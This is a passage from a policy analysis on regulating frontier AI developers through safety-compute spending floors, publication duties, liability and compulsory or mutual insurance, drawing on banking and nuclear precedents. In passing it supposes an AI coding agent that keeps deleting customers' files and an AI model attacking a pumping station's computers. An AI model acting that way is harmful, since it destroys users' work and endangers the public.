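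The optimistic model doesn't improve the leverage ratio, and the switch into riskier loans shows up in the capital ratio, so using both is better than relying on either. But a Lehman-style deal improves the leverage ratio, and neither ratio reflects the losses on bonds. Silicon Valley Bank's parent reported a leverage ratio of about 8%.

The floor under model results also has limits. The standard method gives the example bank risk-weighted assets of 60, so the bank's own model may produce a figure as low as 43.5. The optimistic model's 52.5 is well above that. The floor would stop extreme understatement, but it could miss an understatement as large as the one Behn and colleagues found between estimates for the same borrower.

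Regulators have dealt with one-day deals by changing when they measure. Large American banks now use daily averages over the quarter for most of the assets in their leverage ratio, so removing bonds on the last day hardly changes the result. Losses on bonds need a different remedy, which is to subtract them from capital before calculating any ratio.

These corrections are not in force everywhere. The European Union began phasing in the model floor at 50% in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027. Large American banks already have to meet their requirements under both a standard method and their own models. American agencies relaxed the leverage requirement for the largest banks in a rule that took effect in April 2026, partly because the requirement discouraged those banks from holding government bonds. The agencies had proposed a wider package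 of changes for banks of all sizes on March 19, according to a summary on Columbia Law School's blog.

### Why safety spending is hard to classify

A regulator who doubts that a project is safety research has to judge what the project is for, and many projects have more than one purpose. The regulator can't look for a market price, as a bank supervisor can when doubting an asset's value.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is a well-known example. Safety researchers helped develop it as a way to make AI systems do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. A developer could honestly report its spending on the method as either safety research or product development.

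The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind, and points out that the company knows much more about its projects than a regulator does. Relabelling, which was described earlier as one way to reach a 25% share, would therefore be hard to prove even if an inspector read every project description.

A developer might also count safeguards it uses in its daily work toward a safety spending floor. OpenAI has said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If such monitoring covered everything a developer did, each 100 units of other work would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take a sixth of all compute. That is two-thirds of a 25% floor, and the developer would need to devote only about another 8% of its compute to safety research to meet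 it.

Monitoring can prevent harm, so there is a good case for counting it toward a spending floor. But a floor that does so would lead to much less of the long-term research that supporters of floors want. A drafter could set separate minimums for research and for safeguards in use, so that a developer couldn't meet the research requirement by running its monitors more often.

Regulators could more easily check total compute. Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or runs one. But safety and capability research can both involve training models, so regulators couldn't use this information to tell them apart.

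### Requiring publication instead of judging purpose

The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish whatever they do with the compute they count as safety. An auditor would then only have to check that the company had published the work. The project credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

The rule relies on competition. A developer that used this compute to find a better training method would have to pay for the experiments and then give the method to its rivals. Suppose the experiments cost $10 million, and the method would be worth $25 million to the developer if kept secret but only $5 million once everyone had it. The developer would gain $15 million by keeping the method secret and lose $5 million by publishing it.

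The incentive is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the floor requires the developer to use the compute anyway. The developer may therefore ignore the $10 million and compare only the returns from different published projects. If a capability project is worth $5 million to it and a safety project is worth $1 million, it will still prefer the capability project, unless helping its rivals costs it more than it gains. Publication removes much of the private reward for mislabelling, but it may not make safety research the most attractive choice.

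Starting low, at about 5% of compute, limits what would be lost if developers made that choice. Developers would publish the code and results of every job run on this compute. They could withhold code in categories approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design.

Safety researchers could also ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in individual cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. The government would adjust these arrangements before raising the share to about 25%. Developers could also comply by giving compute to outside non-profit safety groups.

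The project concedes that publication could make the research less useful. A company won't want to use its most advanced code and methods in experiments it must publish, so its safety staff may study older or simpler systems instead. But the most important safety questions may concern the systems the company wants to keep secret. Allowing more secrecy would make the research more relevant, but auditors would again have to judge whether secret research was really about safety.

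Publication may also spread dangerous information. A study of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers before developers fix the weakness. Companies abroad, as well as American rivals, could use any capability progress in the published work. The project limits its domestic proposal to safety research partly because revealing research secrets makes more sense under an international agreement than when one country acts alone.

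A developer could still waste the compute openly by running an enormous experiment that teaches nothing and publishing the full results. Outside researchers would probably notice, and the embarrassment might discourage the developer, but the rule as described doesn't require the work to be good.

The project's alternative is to let companies keep safety research private and have auditors check its purpose. The auditors would also estimate how much a company could gain by using any capability insights in its own models, and the government would adjust the floor accordingly. This would keep the research relevant, but it depends on the kind of judgment the publication rule is meant to avoid.

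Companies could also disguise capability work as service to customers. The project's plan includes a minimum share of compute for outside customers. A developer might sell compute to a friendly firm, which could use it to generate training data and send the data back. The compute would count as customer service while helping to train the developer's next model. The plan would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. According to the project, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to catch cheating if penalties were harsh, but auditors with the access of a trusted employee would be preferable.

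Some outsiders already have similar access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to resolve disputes. The assessments cover how well the safeguards work, so the assessors would need additional records to check what share of spending goes to safety.

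### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute to a safety team shows how little outsiders can learn when a company promises a share of its resources without promising to report it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised compute and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, as several members resigned.

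These accounts came from unnamed sources, and no published figures can confirm or refute them. The wording of the pledge would have made them hard to test anyway. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, 20% over four years could mean 20 units every year, or 2 units in the first year and much more later. Until the four years ended in 2027, the company could have been far behind under the first reading and on schedule under the second.

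A legal floor could remove this ambiguity by specifying a share for each quarter and naming an executive who must certify the figure. It would also need to require the company to report both the share and the total, because an auditor can't check a 20% share without knowing the total.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has disclosed unusually detailed figures because it plans to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's filing that compute was its largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. An amended filing a week later put purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

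These totals could serve as the denominator, but the numerator is much harder to find. As Gan reports, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan's figure of at least 73%, taken from these accounts, covers every use except serving paying customers, including both safety work and capability research.

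Outsiders can't be sure even of the broad division between research and other uses. In the estimates Gan collects, research and development made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A real change in the company's business may explain much of the difference, but outsiders can't tell how much without regular accounts that use a fixed definition.

A single pool also lets a developer raise its safety share of spending by assigning more expensive compute to safety. Rijo reports that Anthropic used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that such compute cost significantly more than similar compute under its long contracts. Suppose a developer has 80 chips that cost $1 each and 20 that cost $2 each, for a total of $120. A 25% floor requires it to spend $30 on safety, which it can do with 30 of the cheap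 chips or 15 of the expensive ones.

If any chip can do any job, assigning the expensive ones to safety doesn't help the safety team. Yet the developer could report 25% while giving the team only 15% of its chips. A rule could prevent this by pricing every chip at the average of $1.20, so that $30 would pay for 25 chips. A share measured in chip-hours would also work if the rule adjusted for differences between types of chip.

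A developer that reported on only one week in each quarter could schedule its large safety experiments for that week, much as Lehman removed assets from its balance sheet at the end of its quarter. Averages from complete job records would be harder to manipulate. An auditor could also compare those records with electricity bills and check what a random sample of jobs did.

These checks could establish that a developer used a quarter of its compute on work that fits the legal definition. The German banks' supervisors could also compare the banks' estimates with actual outcomes, because borrowers eventually defaulted or repaid.

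### How long a false figure can last

Losses eventually expose a bank that has overstated its capital. The bank in the trading example, which reports 10 when an honest estimate would be 15, would have about 15 exceptions in a year instead of two or three, giving its supervisor strong evidence against the model within months. The evidence came too late to save Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank, but creditors and depositors did find out that the reported ratios had been misleading.

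A useless safety budget may produce no evidence that it is useless. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and good safety research would cut this to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the research is useless and 95% if it is good. Because these chances are so close, the developer could report the required share every year without anyone learning that the research was useless. Smaller incidents might give an earlier warning, but only about dangers that resemble them. For other dangers, a catastrophe could be the first clear sign that the research had failed.

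## Require developers to hold funds against harm

For an AI developer, the closest counterpart of bank capital would be a legal duty to keep assets or insurance that can pay for the harm its models cause if safety research fails. Work on responsible AI has so far concentrated on preventing harm, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). A duty to hold funds would help victims after an accident, and it might also make accidents rarer by giving developers more to lose.

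### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this changes behaviour. Someone with assets of $30,000 loses $30,000 whether a court awards the victims $30,000 or $100,000. In another example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. It may build the plant even if the risk to society is too great, and then spend too little on running it safely.

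Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cause harm of 100. Precautions that cost 3 would cut the chance to 5%. They are worth 5% × 100 = 5 to society, so the firm ought to take them. But a firm with assets of 20 can lose only 20, so the precautions are worth 5% × 20 = 1 to the firm, and it won't pay 3. They become worth their cost to the firm once it has assets of 60, because 5% of 60 is 3.

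In the next table, the firm's expected cost is what it spends on care plus what it expects to pay victims. The cost to society is the spending on care plus all the expected harm.

| Firm's assets | Value of care to the firm | Does it take care? | Firm's expected cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | No | 2 | 10 |
| 40 | 2 | No | 4 | 10 |
| 60 | 3 | Yes, just | 6 | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | Yes | 8 | 8 |

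A firm with few assets may also operate when it shouldn't. A firm with assets of 20 that would gain 5 from the activity goes ahead because it expects to pay only 2, but society loses 10. Assets of 60 would deter it, but a firm with the same 60 that would gain 7 still goes ahead, although the activity costs society 8 even with care.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, which gives it a stronger reason to take care. The firm can then spend 3 on care and owe nothing, so taking care is worth the expense once it has assets of 30. But a court has to know what proper care is, and there is little agreement about that for frontier AI.

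Firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause are also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If someone with assets of $30,000 buys cover of $100,000, 70% of the premium covers damages they could not have paid themselves.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government could require firms to have a minimum amount of assets to operate. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this with a rule that lets firms make up a shortfall by buying insurance.

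In Shavell's model, everyone's assets are fixed, so a minimum of 60 shuts out the firm with assets of 20 rather than making it more careful. The rule leads to more care only if the owners put in another 40, as they do in an earlier model by the economist Pitchford.

Shutting firms out can be a mistake. Suppose the firm with assets of 20 would gain 12 from the activity. Even if it takes no care, the expected harm is 10, so society is better off by 2 if it operates. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm without care. Even then, the best minimum is lower than the full harm, because a firm whose assets fall just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, and keeping it out achieves little. The problem is smaller for companies that can borrow against future profits.

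Insurance can keep such firms in business and make them careful if the insurer can see how careful they are. Suppose the law requires 100 in assets and cover together, and insurers charge only the expected cost of claims. The firm with assets of 20 needs cover of about 84 if it takes care, for a premium of 4.2, and about 89 if it doesn't, for a premium of 8.9. Including the cost of care and the expected loss of its remaining assets in an accident, the firm's total expected cost is 8 with care and 10 without, so it takes care.

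If the insurer can't observe care, compulsory insurance can make a firm less careful. A firm with assets of 61 would take care without insurance, because care is worth 5% of 61 to it, slightly more than the 3 that care costs. To meet a requirement of 100, it must buy about 43 of cover. The insurer expects it to be careless and charges 4.3, which leaves the firm with 56.7 to lose. Care is now worth only 2.8 to the firm, so it stops taking it. The effect is stronger for a firm that could have paid for all the harm itself, since insurance now pays for harm the firm would otherwise have covered. In such cases a plain asset requirement may work better.

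Shavell adds that these requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are the firm's own customers. If customers know the risk, they pay less for a dangerous product, so the firm already has a reason to make it safer. A business that buys a coding agent can refuse to renew the contract if the agent keeps deleting files. But people who lose their water supply because an AI model attacked the pumping station's computers may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

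### When care limits the damage

Some precautions make an accident less severe but no less likely. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) adapts Shavell's model to such precautions and reaches a harsher conclusion.

Suppose the chance of an accident is always 10%, but care that costs 3 would cut the harm from 100 to 50. The care still saves society 5 in expected harm. A firm with assets of 20 gains nothing from it, because an accident takes all its assets either way. A firm with assets of 60 expects to pay 6 if it is careless and 8 if it is careful (3 for the care and 5 to victims). A firm needs assets of 80 before care is worthwhile, which is more than the 50 of harm it would do if it were careful.

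Kim and Koh find that firms below this threshold take no care, whereas firms in Shavell's model take less care the poorer they are. If careless firms do enough harm, the best policy is to ban every firm below the threshold.

An AI developer may prevent an accident by testing a model before release, and may limit the damage from one by building a quick way to shut down every copy. A developer that expects any serious accident to bankrupt it has no financial reason to pay for the shutdown system. A rule that based the required funds on the damage a well-prepared developer would cause could therefore set them too low.

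### Which AI developers could not pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this theory to frontier AI. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would probably gain from compulsory insurance. Trout finished the research before joining, and the company didn't fund it.

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and considers which developers could pay a sudden bill of that size. The table shows the results, based on the companies' finances in mid-2025.

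| Developer | Finances in mid-2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each | Yes |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, with Elon Musk's backing | Probably |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, but making large losses | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, but making losses | Only if investors supplied more money |
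| Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Valued at between $1 billion and $13 billion | Probably not |

These answers are already dated. Anthropic's amended 2026 filing listed purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, almost 15 times the valuation Trout used. The company has clearly grown, but it also has to pay these commitments, and after an accident its suppliers might compete with the victims for its money.

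A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a developer could pay for the harm it causes. Much of a young developer's value lies in its software, brand and staff, which Trout points out may be worth little in a bankruptcy. Suppose a developer has assets of 100, half of them software and reputation, and debts of 40. Its equity of 60 would cover an accident that does damage of 50, provided its assets kept their value. But if the accident also makes the software and reputation worthless, the developer has only 50 left to pay debts and damages of 90. A rule modelled on bank capital would therefore have to count only assets that keep their value after an accident, such as government bonds held by a third party.

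Trout concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay for harm is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. He thinks the race for customers and founders' overconfidence matter more. A developer also has too little reason to pay for safety research that helps its rivals, or to protect a reputation that the whole industry shares.

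This is an intuition about two executives, and Trout also cites studies in which firms that couldn't pay for environmental damage took too little care. But the intuition fits the banking evidence that more capital makes crises milder without clearly making them rarer. If Trout is right, requiring developers to hold more money would protect victims but might do little to prevent accidents. He therefore wants an outside insurer with its own money at stake.

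### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for the small AI accidents that have happened so far. Standard policies are less suited to catastrophes because they exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for each claim. Trout therefore contrasts a broad insurance mandate, which he thinks would achieve little, with a narrow one aimed at catastrophes.

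| | Broad mandate | Trout's preferred mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, often small and frequent | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
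| Self-insurance through a subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

The ban on self-insurance concerns captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If Google insured itself through a captive, it would still pay for its own accidents, and no independent party would have a reason to inspect its models.

Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects hardly anyone would offer more than $500 million, so a $2 billion mandate could stop frontier development unless someone set up a new insurer. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the hypothetical developer from earlier, spending $12 billion a year, could afford.

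Trout's favoured solution is a mutual, an insurer that belongs to its policyholders. The frontier developers would insure each other, so each would have a reason to make sure the others were careful. They could lend the mutual their engineers, and it would return any surplus to them. Since one mutual would cover the whole industry, it could also pay for safety research without rival insurers benefiting.

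In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes that developers first form a mutual insurer voluntarily, with the government's blessing. If they failed to, the government could make cover compulsory and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint-underwriting company that spreads the risk among them. Trout argues that a mutual would be independent enough to discipline its members because no single developer would control its board. But that independence doesn't help if all the developers prefer low standards.

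Compulsory insurance also needs a law that makes developers liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer pays only what its client owes, so if the client owes nothing, the insurer has no reason to reduce the harm. Trout would make developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, so that insurers would gain more from preventing accidents than from disputing who was at fault.

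### Whether insurers would make AI safer

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers could do this job. They point to cyber insurance, which they say has done little in more than two decades to reduce companies' exposure to attacks.

Cyber insurers lacked data because most organisations didn't have to report attacks. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Insurers usually judged a client's security from a long questionnaire that missed important technical details, and set premiums mainly by revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often paid no less, as in Shavell's model when the insurer can't observe care. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who kept investigation findings out of the record, which reduced what the client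 might owe but not the chance of another attack.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult for insurers. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, and most insurers don't employ people who could audit a model. Many businesses depend on a few models, so one failure could lead to claims from all those businesses at once. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws such as California's SB 53, because the reports it requires can give regulators and insurers better data.

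Trout agrees that pricing will be hard but thinks cyber insurers have begun to solve the problem. They now scan clients' systems continuously, and many require basic protections before selling a policy. An insurer could test an AI model by attacking it, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size would make rapid expansion more expensive, although it wouldn't reward the developer for being careful.

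Insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters well. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000. But Trout's review also found that the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic caught insurers unprepared. Insurers did badly when they hadn't thought of the danger at all, which is a serious weakness when they are insuring a technology whose worst failures nobody has seen.

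A specialised insurer would avoid some of the problems in the cyber market. Cyber insurers kept their checks light because they feared losing clients to competitors, but an insurer that was the only source of compulsory cover wouldn't have that worry. Trout notes that Schwarcz, in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, accepted that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. But even a specialised insurer would have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so it would still depend on the same uncertain tests and risk estimates as a regulator.

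### How nuclear operators pay for accidents

American nuclear operators already must show they can pay for harm to the public. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private insurance with a promise by all operators to share the cost of a large accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

| Source of money | Amount available |
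|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Payments from all operators, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on those payments | $0.75 billion |
| Total | $16.3 billion |

If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would owe the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each reactor. The federal rule in eCFR's *Title 10*, as of August 2026, limits the charge to about $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take five years.

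Operators must show every year that they could make these payments. They can do this with, for example, a bank's letter of credit, government securities deposited with a third party, or accounts showing that they could raise the money within three months. The commission may suspend or revoke the licence of an operator without adequate protection.

When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers had $140 million of cover available and gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The cover was enough, but a worse accident could cause far more damage.

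The act also limits how much operators can owe. If an accident did $50 billion of damage, the $16.3 billion would run out and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. In Shavell's terms, the limit makes operators legally judgment-proof for the largest accidents, so preventing those accidents depends more on safety inspections and rules.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the nuclear industry to share the cost. Six developers would have to promise $2.5 billion each to match the $15 billion that nuclear operators would pay together. An AI disaster might also scare investors away from the whole industry, which would make it harder for the other developers to pay just when victims needed the money. A drafter could reduce this danger by requiring developers to deposit safe assets in advance rather than promise to pay later.

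### Harm beyond the fund

Even $20 billion is small compared with some possible losses. Trout cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, and they need it for fires, storms and car crashes too.

Once damage exceeds a developer's assets and insurance, a larger disaster costs the company no more than a smaller one. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests using punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done. A court could impose them after minor accidents that might have been much worse. Suppose a developer with assets of 60 has a 0.1% chance of causing harm of 1,000. It can pay only 60, so the expected harm it doesn't pay for is 0.1% × 940 = 0.94. If the same weakness also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident, punitive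 damages of 18.8 after each one would make up the shortfall, because 5% of 18.8 is 0.94. The court would need a good estimate of how likely the disaster was, and the method fails if the disaster comes without any minor accidents first.

Funds are also of little use when nobody can prove who caused the harm, or when money can't repair it.

A spending floor could fill one gap that liability and insurance leave. A post from the Institute for Law & AI points out that liability alone can't solve the public-good problem in safety research. A developer pays the full cost of its research but shares the benefit of any useful discovery with its rivals, so it would underinvest even if it had to pay for every accident it caused. A floor with a duty to publish would support that research directly, and a mutual insurer could add to that support.

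Process standards would help with the information problem. Incident reports under laws like SB 53 would give insurers data, and independent audits would let them charge careful developers less. Insurers would then have a financial reason to read the audits closely, which regulators may lack.

Under a law that combined these measures, the hypothetical developer might have to spend at least $2 billion a year on safety research, submit to audits and carry $2 billion of insurance. If one of its models did $3 billion of damage, the insurer would pay the first $2 billion and the developer would have to pay the rest. The law should not let the developer count its insurance premiums towards the spending floor. Otherwise a premium of $200 million would cut the required research spending by a tenth, and a developer with more dangerous models would pay higher premiums and so could spend even less on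 research.
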